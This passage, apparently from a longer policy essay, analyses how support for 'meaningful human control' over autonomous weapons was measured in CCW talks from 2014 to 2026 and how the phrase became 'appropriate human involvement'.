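| India | Mentioned it as an option in 2014 | Cautious |
| Pakistan | Called for one throughout | In favour |
| France | Considered it premature | Did not say, but wanted to renew the existing mandate |

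Pakistan and France both called the phrase vague, but Pakistan wanted a treaty quickly and France did not want a ban at that stage. A better definition would have addressed part of France's complaint and some of India's, but Pakistan would still have had no ban, and the technology gap that worried India would have remained.

Russia's later conduct suggests that it mainly objected to binding rules. The Group of Governmental Experts met in November 2017 with a mandate to work on the definition that Russia had said was missing. According to OODA Loop's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017), Russia announced there that it would adhere to no international ban, moratorium or regulation on LAWS. Its earlier questions may have been sincere, but answering them would probably not have won its support for such rules.

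France moved in the other direction, later supporting an instrument, possibly a new CCW protocol, that would preserve "sufficient human control" (France, 2024). "Sufficient" is hardly more exact than "meaningful", so vagueness alone cannot explain why France had held back earlier.

In September 2026 Russia, China and India allowed the Group of Governmental Experts to adopt its report by consensus. The adoption did not by itself bind any of them to a treaty or to a legal duty of meaningful human control.

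## How wide the support was: counts and chairs' reports, 2014–2015

After the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014, campaigners called meaningful human control "the primary point of common ground", though their own figures showed less support than that suggests. They named ten states that had stressed it, about a quarter of those that spoke. In the opening debate of April 2015, they counted 18 states with an interest in the phrase, a little over half of the speakers. More states agreed that humans should keep some kind of control. The chairs of both meetings wrote about human control in summaries that no state had to approve. The CCW's annual meetings, which needed consensus, twice renewed the talks without mentioning human control in the mandate.

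### May 2014: ten states or five

In the overview of her 2014 report, Wareham wrote that "most nations that spoke" had highlighted the importance of meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions, and she named ten of them. Her session notes show how differently the ten expressed themselves, but most of the notes are paraphrases and so only a rough guide to each state's words.

| State | What Wareham's session notes record | On Article 36's list? |
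|---|---|---|
| Austria | Weapons without meaningful human control violate IHL | Yes |
| Croatia | Human control is vital; meaningful human control could be the basis for further action | Yes |
| France | "Permanent human control" | No |
| Germany | Meaningful human control over the decision of life and death | Yes |
| Ireland | Control must be effective; meaningful human control is a topic for later talks | No |
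| Mexico | "A significant level of human control" | No |
| Netherlands | How could the law recognise meaningful human control? | No |
| Norway | LAWS would lack any meaningful human control | Yes |
| Switzerland | What could constitute meaningful human control? | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Committed to meaningful human control over all weapons | No |

According to these notes, eight of the ten used the full phrase. Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland used it mainly to raise a question or suggest a topic, and the other five used it to state a position. The United Kingdom's inclusion is surprising because it told campaigners two years later that its policy did not use the concept. Wareham does not quote the British delegate directly, so the word "meaningful" may be hers.

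By a count of the speakers in Wareham's notes, 39 states spoke at least once during the week. "Most" would mean at least 20 of these, and the ten named states are 26 per cent. Wareham offered the ten as examples, and her list leaves out Argentina, which called the concept of paramount importance. But the total approaches 20 only if one also counts much looser remarks, such as Brazil's call for "meaningful supervision", the Holy See's for "meaningful human intervention" and Sweden's view that humans should never be out of the loop.

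In a shorter list, Article 36 credited Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland with "strong statements about the requirement for human control over individual attacks". This test is stricter than Wareham's because it refers to individual attacks, but looser because it omits the word "meaningful". Wareham's summaries do not show any of the five mentioning individual attacks, so if Article 36's description is accurate, the evidence must be in the full statements.

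All five are also on Wareham's list. Together, the two lists suggest that a small group of governments felt strongly about human control and a somewhat larger group was willing to discuss it. Very few objected. To Wareham, only India and the United States seemed hesitant on the last day, although Pakistan had refused to accept the phrase in place of a ban. "Common ground" is therefore a fair description only in the sense that few governments opposed the idea, since most had not endorsed it.

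More than half of the 87 states at the meeting did not speak. Belarus said on the last day that most delegations had not yet formed a position, and Wareham agreed that few had developed a national policy. Most of the silent states probably had no view to report.

### April 2015: eighteen, nineteen or two-thirds

A year later Wareham gave more precise figures. Thirty-two states spoke in the opening debate on 13 April. She wrote in her report that 18 of them "expressed interest" in meaningful human control, though her footnote to that sentence names 19: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ecuador, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

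The extra state is almost certainly Greece. Wareham does not include it among the 32 speakers, and it is also missing from Reaching Critical Will's list of statements in the debate. Greece first appears in Wareham's notes two days later, in the legal session, where it was uneasy about leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, but the notes do not record it using the phrase. Without Greece, the footnote contains 18 names, which matches the text and is 56 per cent of the 32 speakers.

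Wareham's summary gives a higher figure, with "two-thirds of the states that spoke" in the same debate referring to the need for "meaningful or effective or adequate human control". Two-thirds of 32 is 21 or 22 states, so three or four governments must have used one of the other adjectives without showing interest in the campaigners' phrase. Wareham does not name them. The American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not fit the description because it concerns judgment, not control.

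The two figures also measure different attitudes. A state that refers to the *need* for control accepts that humans must have it, but a state interested in a concept may only want to hear more about it. The higher figure is therefore better evidence of agreement on human control in general, and the lower figure is better evidence of attention to the phrase "meaningful human control".

Neither figure covers the whole week. At least 47 states spoke during the week, and those that did not speak in the opening debate included India, Russia and Belarus, which all had doubts or questions about the phrase. Poland spoke on Monday and is not among the 19, but it took up the phrase the next day. Poland and the 19 states in the footnote make 20, or 43 per cent of the 47.

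| Count | States | Share of speakers | Share of states attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's "strong statements", May 2014 | 5 | 13% of 39 | 6% of 87 |
| Wareham's named examples, May 2014 | 10 | 26% of 39 | 11% of 87 |
| Interest in the phrase, opening debate, April 2015 | 18 | 56% of 32 | 20% of 90 |
| "Meaningful or effective or adequate" control, same debate | 21 or 22 | About two-thirds of 32 | 23–24% of 90 |
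| Interest in the phrase, whole week, April 2015 | 20 | 43% of 47 | 22% of 90 |

The table cannot show how fast support grew, because the 2014 list consists of examples, while the 2015 figure was meant as a full count of one debate. The last column is also a poor measure of opinion, because every silent state counts as uninterested. China warned against the opposite mistake of treating silent states as supporters.

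### What counts as support

A government could show interest in the phrase and still resist what Article 36 wanted from it. South Korea is one of the 18, but it thought any prompt decision would be premature. Switzerland is another, but the day after the debate it said that words such as "meaningful" had no meaning by themselves. France is not on the list because it had called the notion too vague, but at the end of the week it named meaningful human control as a subject for further debate, which by the same standard also counts as interest.

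The number of supporters falls quickly as the definition of support gets stricter. Many governments wanted to discuss meaningful human control. Fewer, such as Germany, said that their own forces would keep it. Austria went further in 2014, telling the meeting that weapons without such control were already unlawful, and Croatia said in 2015 that a treaty ban on them should not be unthinkable. Only positions like Austria's and Croatia's come near the legal duty that Article 36 proposed, and very few of the 18 had taken one.

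Israel observed in 2015 that even governments that used the phrase "meaningful human control" had "different understandings of its meaning". Wareham accepted that not everyone understood the concept in the same way but still saw "a point of convergence for many". Looking back at the first meeting, she now called the phrase common ground "for many of the participating nations", a qualification she had not made in her 2014 report.

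### Simon-Michel's report on the first meeting

The chairs had less reason than the campaigners to exaggerate support for the phrase. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel circulated a four-page draft on the last afternoon of the 2014 meeting. Delegations looked through it but did not debate it, because it was his own report. He restored the word "informal" to the title and added four states to the list of participants. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) dates the final version, CCW/MSP/2014/3, to 11 June 2014.

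Simon-Michel's report had two sentences on meaningful human control, which Article 36 quoted from the draft. He wrote that "many interventions" had presented it as an idea that "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", and that some delegations wanted the CCW to study it further.

Simon-Michel counted interventions, not states, and one delegation can intervene several times. The passage is in the technical part of his report, where he presents the phrase as possibly helpful for understanding autonomy, not as a rule about attacks. A state could find the notion useful and also want to study it, as the Netherlands did, so the two sentences do not divide states into supporters and opponents. Wareham's summary of the ways forward he listed includes exchanging information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research and a pre-emptive ban, but not a duty of human control.

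Wareham nevertheless wrote that the chair's report "reflects this emerging consensus" around the concept. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* made the same claim in almost the same words. The two accounts are not independent, since Reaching Critical Will's staff had supplied some of the notes for Wareham's report. Both cited a passage in which Simon-Michel had also recorded requests for further study.

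UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, kept closer to his text. It reported that many states welcomed the concept "as a useful basis for discussion", while others said it needed further development and study. UNIDIR itself spoke in favour of meaningful human control at the CCW's annual meeting that November, which makes its more cautious reading of the May meeting more credible.

### How the phrase gained a session of its own

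Simon-Michel's report was not binding, but the mandate required him to present it, "objectively reflecting the discussions held", to the annual meeting that decided whether the talks would go on. The diplomats who negotiated the next mandate, including those whose governments had not attended in May, therefore had his account in front of them. Although any state could block a mandate under the consensus rule, none could strike a sentence from a chair's personal summary. Once the phrase "meaningful human control" was in a UN document, its supporters could cite that document instead of their own notes, and the next chair had good grounds for putting it on the programme.

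The next chair, Michael Biontino, had run the technical sessions in 2014. On the last morning, he told delegates that they widely agreed on always keeping "some sort of human control" but had no clear definition of "what this control should look like".

Biontino consulted governments before the April 2015 meeting. A few weeks ahead of it, he sent delegations a "food-for-thought" paper on the issues to be covered and an annotated programme of work, both in the official UN languages. In the US opening statement, Meier welcomed the paper and thanked Biontino for his preparations. Reaching Critical Will lists the paper under Germany, although Biontino was acting as chair.

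The programme devoted the afternoon of 14 April to the "characteristics" of LAWS. Delegates were to consider what features could help them understand the weapons, the notion of meaningful human control, and autonomy in the critical functions. Meaningful human control had started as a campaign proposal and was now on a diplomatic agenda, although no state had voted for it. Maya Brehm, one of the four invited speakers, gave a presentation on it. Eleven months earlier, she had explained the idea on behalf of Article 36 at a lunchtime event outside the official programme of the first meeting.

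The session on meaningful human control drew more criticism than the opening debate had. Of the eleven states that spoke, France, India, Pakistan and Switzerland questioned the phrase's meaning or usefulness. Belarus agreed with France that the concept needed clarifying, and China denied that everyone was in favour of it. Poland was the clearest supporter, and the Netherlands linked the concept to its weapons reviews. Australia, Cuba and the United Kingdom spoke mainly about other matters.

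This result looks very different from the previous day's 56 per cent. In an opening debate, governments can mention a popular phrase in passing, and those that dislike it can leave it out. When the phrase is itself the topic, governments with objections have a reason to speak. The session was therefore a better test of opposition than the opening debate, which was a better guide to how far the vocabulary had spread.

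### Biontino's report on the second meeting

On the last day, Biontino presented a 27-page report, again in a personal capacity. In the draft, he wrote that "there seems to be a widespread understanding" that a weapon would need "some kind of human control" to be legally and ethically acceptable. He had drawn almost the same conclusion from the 2014 technical sessions.

Biontino's sentence goes further than Simon-Michel's in connecting human control with whether a weapon is acceptable, not just with the study of autonomy. But "some kind of human control" is much weaker than "meaningful human control", since even the operator in Article 36's fire-button example has some control. The United States and Israel, which preferred to speak of human judgment, could accept the sentence with little difficulty. It describes what most delegations shared, but it omits the word "meaningful", where their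 disagreement began.

A chair could also call a view "widespread" when many delegations did not share it. On the same day, Biontino told delegates that there had been "widespread" calls to focus on transparency, an idea that his own government was promoting and that his discussion paper had asked about. Of the ten states that had spoken about transparency in the panel that had just ended, China, India, Belarus and Russia called the topic premature, and Cuba and Sierra Leone wanted first to settle what they were discussing. Other governments had supported transparency earlier in the week, so his remark had some basis.

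His finding on human control has better support. Wareham's two-thirds figure is consistent with it, as are Russia's rejection of losing control over weapons and France's reliance on humans for every decision to fire. Both states had doubts about the word "meaningful", but neither defended weapons without human control.

### The annual meetings of November 2014 and November 2015

Little of this support reached the texts that states had to accept at the CCW's annual meetings. Twenty speakers addressed autonomous weapons at the November 2014 meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons*. This account is more useful than most because it distinguishes the full phrase from looser wording. Half of those it lists as stressing "meaningful human control" over attacks were states: Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and South Africa. The others were UNIDIR and three campaign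 groups. Germany and Sweden stressed human control over life-and-death decisions.

In *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), Article 36 tried to shift the discussion from the phrase to military practice by asking governments to bring to the next meeting concrete examples of how they managed weapons that already detect and engage targets. Such examples would have helped clarify what "meaningful" meant. They would also have made support easier to measure, since states could have compared actual controls instead of wording.

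After the May meeting, Wareham had hoped that the concept could provide "a firm basis for continued discussions" under the next mandate. Most speakers in November wanted the informal talks to continue, but Russia doubted that they should, and India thought the existing mandate broad enough. The chair, Remigiusz Henczel of Poland, proposed five days of informal discussion with documentation, and nobody objected. The adopted text, which UNODA reproduces, does not mention documentation and hardly differs from the previous mandate, except that it allows "up to five days" instead of the four days of 2014.

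By the time the parties met again in November 2015, they had Biontino's much longer report. Germany and other states repeated that meaningful human control was necessary. Reaching Critical Will attributed support for the concept by the end of the second meeting to "the majority of delegations". That description is defensible for the speakers in the opening debate, but hard to defend for all 90 states that attended, where a majority would be 46.

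At least a dozen governments had asked in April for a Group of Governmental Experts. They got a third informal meeting instead, under a mandate that Reaching Critical Will called "essentially the same" as before. Every party had to agree, and neither the phrase "meaningful human control" nor a formal group had that level of support.

The only new provision allowed the 2016 meeting to agree recommendations by consensus and send them to the CCW's review conference that December. Switzerland had suggested drafting recommendations, or a more collective form of report, at the end of the first meeting. The campaign welcomed the change because it pointed towards a concrete result. The change also meant that any state could object to the wording of a recommendation on human control, whereas Simon-Michel and Biontino had been free to choose their own words on the subject.

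## How the phrase became "appropriate human involvement" in 2016

The third Geneva meeting ended on 15 April 2016 with the first text on the human role in LAWS that all delegations present had accepted. The text referred to "appropriate human involvement", not "meaningful human control". The chair, Michael Biontino, called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and the American term, appropriate human judgment. In December the CCW's Fifth Review Conference adopted the text and created a Group of Governmental Experts, in a decision that did not itself mention the human role.

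### What the new mandate allowed

The 2016 mandate let the experts "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", as quoted by UNODA. Unlike the chairs' reports, these recommendations needed every delegation's consent. According to Wareham, Ambassador Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, who presided over the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015, secured the parties' consent to the new clause.

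The clause did not require the experts to agree on anything, and it limited any recommendations to further work. If they had stated that every weapon must remain under meaningful human control, a government that disliked the statement could have argued that it fell outside the mandate because it was a conclusion about the weapons themselves. But recommendations could describe what a future group should discuss, and for that the delegations needed a term for the human role.

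"Meaningful human control" was the obvious candidate. In February 2016 two UN special rapporteurs, one of them Christof Heyns, had recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control", and Austria drew delegates' attention to their report. The campaign had asked for the phrase to be a topic in every session, but the programme put it in one afternoon panel with human judgment and numerical indicators of autonomy. The 2015 programme had named meaningful human control but not human judgment, the rival American term.

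### Four drafts in four days

On Monday 11 April, Biontino told delegates that they already shared the view that "lethal force should not be delegated to machines without possibility of human intervention". A year earlier, his government had rejected life-and-death decisions by machines in almost the same words. He promised to circulate draft recommendations early in the week and to hold consultations open to everyone in the room.

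Wareham gives enough detail to reconstruct the timetable.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 12 April, morning | Biontino introduces his first draft |
| Wednesday 13 April, evening | First round of informal consultations |
| Thursday 14 April, lunch break | Second round |
| Friday 15 April, lunch break | Third round |
| Friday, 5 pm | The formal meeting resumes after bilateral talks on the draft |
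| Friday, about 5:50 pm | States agree to the fourth draft, with an addition from India |

Biontino said everything in the first draft came from the previous year's discussions and Monday's debate. Officials handed out copies while campaigners were still calling for stronger action in their opening statements.

The three rounds of consultations lasted more than four hours in all and were off the record. Campaigners attended, but Wareham does not attribute any proposal to a government. She quotes the wording on the human role only from the final text and does not say who suggested "involvement" or which draft introduced it.

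By her account, she asked states in the first round to "retain clear language on human control of weapons systems". "Retain" suggests that the first draft contained such language and that she feared it would be removed, but she may have meant only that states should keep to the terms they had used in debate.

Biontino's remark on Monday is a better starting point for a comparison. Both his remark and the text that states accepted on Friday mention lethal force and its delegation. Biontino had described a limit on what states should do, but the Friday text described states' views on two subjects as critically important: "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force", and the delegation of such force. "Intervention" had also become "involvement". Intervention requires that a person be able to step in while the weapon is operating, but involvement may end when the weapon is launched,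 or earlier.

This comparison shows how much weaker the wording was once every delegation had to accept it. Delegations did not necessarily remove Biontino's sentence from a draft, since he may never have put it in one.

### What "appropriate human involvement" meant

The recommendations attached "critical importance" to views on appropriate human involvement but did not require any human involvement. A government could therefore agree to the wording while believing that some weapons needed very little human involvement once launched.

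"Appropriate human involvement" would have been a looser standard than either of the terms it replaced, because a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it or judging whether it is justified. An operator who fires whenever a light comes on is involved but doesn't judge whether the attack is justified. A commander may decide carefully to launch a weapon, then lose control of it when contact is lost.

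| Wording | Operator who fires when a light comes on | Commander who loses contact after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks (Article 36) | Fails | Passes only if the commander could foresee what the weapon might hit |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | The operator exercises no judgment, though designers and commanders may have done so | Passes if the weapon and the mission justify it |
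| Possibility of human intervention (Biontino's opening remark) | Passes if the operator can hold fire | Fails |
| Appropriate human involvement (the recommendations) | Depends on what "appropriate" means | Depends on what "appropriate" means |

Both people in the last row are clearly involved, so whether their involvement meets the standard depends entirely on the word "appropriate". According to Acheson's *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016), the United States had told the meeting that there was no "one size fits all" standard for human control and that states needed "flexible policy standards". "Appropriate" suited that approach well. A government that wanted a minimum standard for every attack could also accept the word, but it would have to argue for its interpretation later.

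The reference to "lethal force" narrowed the subject, because Article 36 had asked for control over attacks, which include attacks on objects. Switzerland had questioned the word "lethal" that week for a similar reason. An attack on an unmanned radar might not count as lethal force, even if the weapon could just as easily have struck an airport.

The idea of human involvement had already come up in the talks. In 2015 Israel used "the appropriate degree of human involvement" as a general description of the competing phrases, and Wareham notes that on 13 April 2016 Poland said a human should always be involved in the targeting process. The compromise was closest to Israel's wording, although there is no evidence that Israel proposed it. The term was broad enough to describe all the rival positions, and all sides could accept it.

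### What each side gave up

Supporters of meaningful human control gave up the words "meaningful" and "control" and the link to individual attacks. In return, every participating state agreed that views on the human role were critically important, which no earlier mandate had mentioned. Supporters also got the word "delegation", which implies that a machine can take over a decision from a human. The United States and Israel had denied that it can.

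The United States gave up the word "judgment" but conceded little, because "involvement" also covers the stages before an attack, such as design and testing. The new word did drop the suggestion of quality, since judgment can be good or bad. It also allowed for a person to be involved without thinking, whereas the American policy had at least required someone to think about the weapon.

"Rapprochement" is a fair description of the wording, since "involvement" replaced both "control" and the American term "judgment". In substance, the new phrase was closer to the American position because it left open how much humans would be involved and when. Wareham fairly called the phrase "awkward", but it had the advantage that no government had yet defined it in its own favour.

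The remaining concessions were about next steps. Under the recommendations, states "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts to explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". The fourteen states that wanted a ban accepted a group with no instruction to negotiate one. Acheson called the mandate unambitious and said it reflected neither the pace of technology nor the urgency of keeping meaningful human control. Russia, which thought formal talks premature, accepted a text that could lead to them.

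The proposed group was to identify the characteristics of LAWS and write a working definition. It would also consider compliance with IHL, ethical and moral questions, regional and global security, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, the spread of the weapons to non-state actors, and the risks of cyber operations. Wareham's account of this list does not include human control. The human role appeared in a separate sentence about views, so the group had a clearer instruction to define the weapons than to define the control people should have over them.

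Delegations also used "appropriate" to postpone a disagreement about how long to meet. There was wide support for about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018, but a footnote said only that states would consult on the "appropriate period of time". They had to settle that question by December to book the meetings, but they did not have to settle what human involvement was appropriate.

### The closing session

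Four governments commented on the recommendations before or as the meeting accepted them. China was not satisfied with the text but could live with it. India was "willing to live with" a reference to weapons reviews if the others added "in the context of LAWS", and they did. Cuba supported India and accepted the draft "in the spirit of it being a compromise". Russia called the recommendations "informal" and said that agreeing to them "will not prejudge the results to be achieved" in December.

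Wareham does not record any of the four mentioning human involvement. China did not explain its dissatisfaction, at least in her notes. India was concerned about the reviews. It had said two days earlier that not all states carry them out, so it may have wanted to avoid any suggestion of a general duty to review every weapon. Russia's reservation covered the whole text, which left Russia free to oppose the expert group later.

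Their remarks also show that, under the consensus rule, a state that could "live with" a sentence had agreed only not to block it. The state had not adopted the sentence as its policy and could return to its own wording at the next meeting.

Biontino told delegates that the decision "shows we are moving forward and can now concentrate on substance". But much of that substance concerned the human role, and the delegations had agreed on a phrase for it only by leaving the phrase undefined.

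The same afternoon, he presented a 16-page draft of his own report, based on his daily oral summaries. China, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom commented on it. Like the earlier chairs' reports, it was a personal document. Both the report and the recommendations went to the Review Conference, but only the recommendations could determine what the new group would do.

### The Review Conference of December 2016

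Before the conference, most governments had accepted the idea of a formal group. The president-designate, Ambassador Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan, held a preparatory meeting from 31 August to 2 September. Most speakers supported the April recommendations, but few said how long the group should meet or who should chair it. Thirty-six states raised autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, and most also supported the group.

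The Review Conference met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December. Biontino presented his report on the second day, after which 31 states gave their views on the proposed mandate. According to Wareham, "many states" affirmed the need to keep human control over the selection of targets and the use of force. She does not name these states or use the word "meaningful" in her summary. Her account is evidence that human control in general still had broad support, but not that many states used the campaigners' phrase or accepted a legal duty based on it.

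Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela joined the call for a ban, bringing the total to 19 states. Switzerland presented a joint statement with Brazil, Chile, Finland, the Netherlands, South Africa, South Korea and Sweden. The statement emphasised compliance with existing law and proposed discussing best practices and technical standards. Chile had endorsed a ban in April, so it evidently thought states could seek new law while improving compliance with existing law. The campaign considered best practices short of a ban insufficient.

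Some of the strongest versions of the original idea came from national politicians. On 8 December, nine Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Jim McGovern, asked their government to seek a CCW protocol that would "require meaningful human control over target selection and engagement for each individual attack". This was close to Article 36's proposal and very far from what American diplomats had supported in Geneva. Four days later, a member of the Belgian parliament proposed a national ban on weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human intervention", which kept the campaigners' word "meaningful" but replaced "control" with "intervention".

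#### What the decision said

Russia was the only country in the debate that did not support an expert group. It opposed the idea until Janjua was about to close the matter, then said it still considered formal talks premature but would "simply abstain from making any statement against" the group. It said it did not traditionally block arms control discussions that left its military defence capacity intact. Russia could let a group discuss "appropriate human involvement" because the phrase was not a rule and did not oblige it to change any weapon.

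The conference then adopted its final report by consensus. Decision 1 created a Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, open to all interested states. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India and report to the CCW's next annual meeting. That was twice as long as the previous informal meeting, but far less than the six weeks over two years that many had wanted.

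Decision 1, as Wareham quotes it, does not contain "meaningful human control", "human judgment" or "appropriate human involvement". But in that decision the conference told the group to work in line with the April recommendations, which it also adopted, so "appropriate human involvement" became part of the group's instructions by reference. "Meaningful human control" did not, so the diplomats who met in 2017 could still discuss it but could not cite the mandate as proof that states had accepted it.

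### In what sense the phrase was a reference point

In 2016, Wareham called meaningful human control a "touchstone" of the debate. She coordinated the campaign that promoted the phrase, but statements by governments that had not accepted it support her description. The United States explained "appropriate levels of human judgment" by saying why it was more useful than "meaningful human control". New Zealand mentioned "meaningful" alongside two alternative adjectives. Biontino also had to mention the phrase to explain the compromise that replaced it.

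Delegates could state a position on "meaningful human control" by saying whether they rejected the word "meaningful", the word "control" or the proposal to turn the phrase into law. The phrase was familiar to every delegation but did not oblige any of them to do anything. Neither the wording on the human role agreed in April nor Decision 1 in December contained it, so it had no meaning that all the parties had endorsed.

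Most of the governments concerned about LAWS wanted some form of human control. Acheson saw an "emerging picture" in which human control over critical functions would separate permissible weapons from unacceptable ones, but the agreed texts drew no such boundary. Acheson also noted that some states wanted meaningful human control over all weapons but rejected new rules to require it.

The phrase may even have benefited from being left out of the agreed texts. To win agreement from the United States and Russia, supporters might have had to accept a definition under which any careful decision to launch a weapon counted as meaningful control. Without an official definition, Article 36 and others could keep using the phrase in its strict sense, as the American legislators did. But governments could also use it loosely, or say that they supported human control and decide for themselves how much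 to require.

### What followed, up to November 2026

The expert group's draft text later tried to combine the rival nouns in the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. Delegates were still debating what this meant in September 2025, when 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The group's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, includes a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, as the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Just before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standards and did not require constant direct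 control, a United Nations transcript shows. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed an anonymously sourced account that American and Russian diplomats had deleted a requirement to operate the weapons in a "predictable and reliable" way, which Article 36 had counted among the elements of meaningful control. At the Seventh Review Conference that November, a clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia refused the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.
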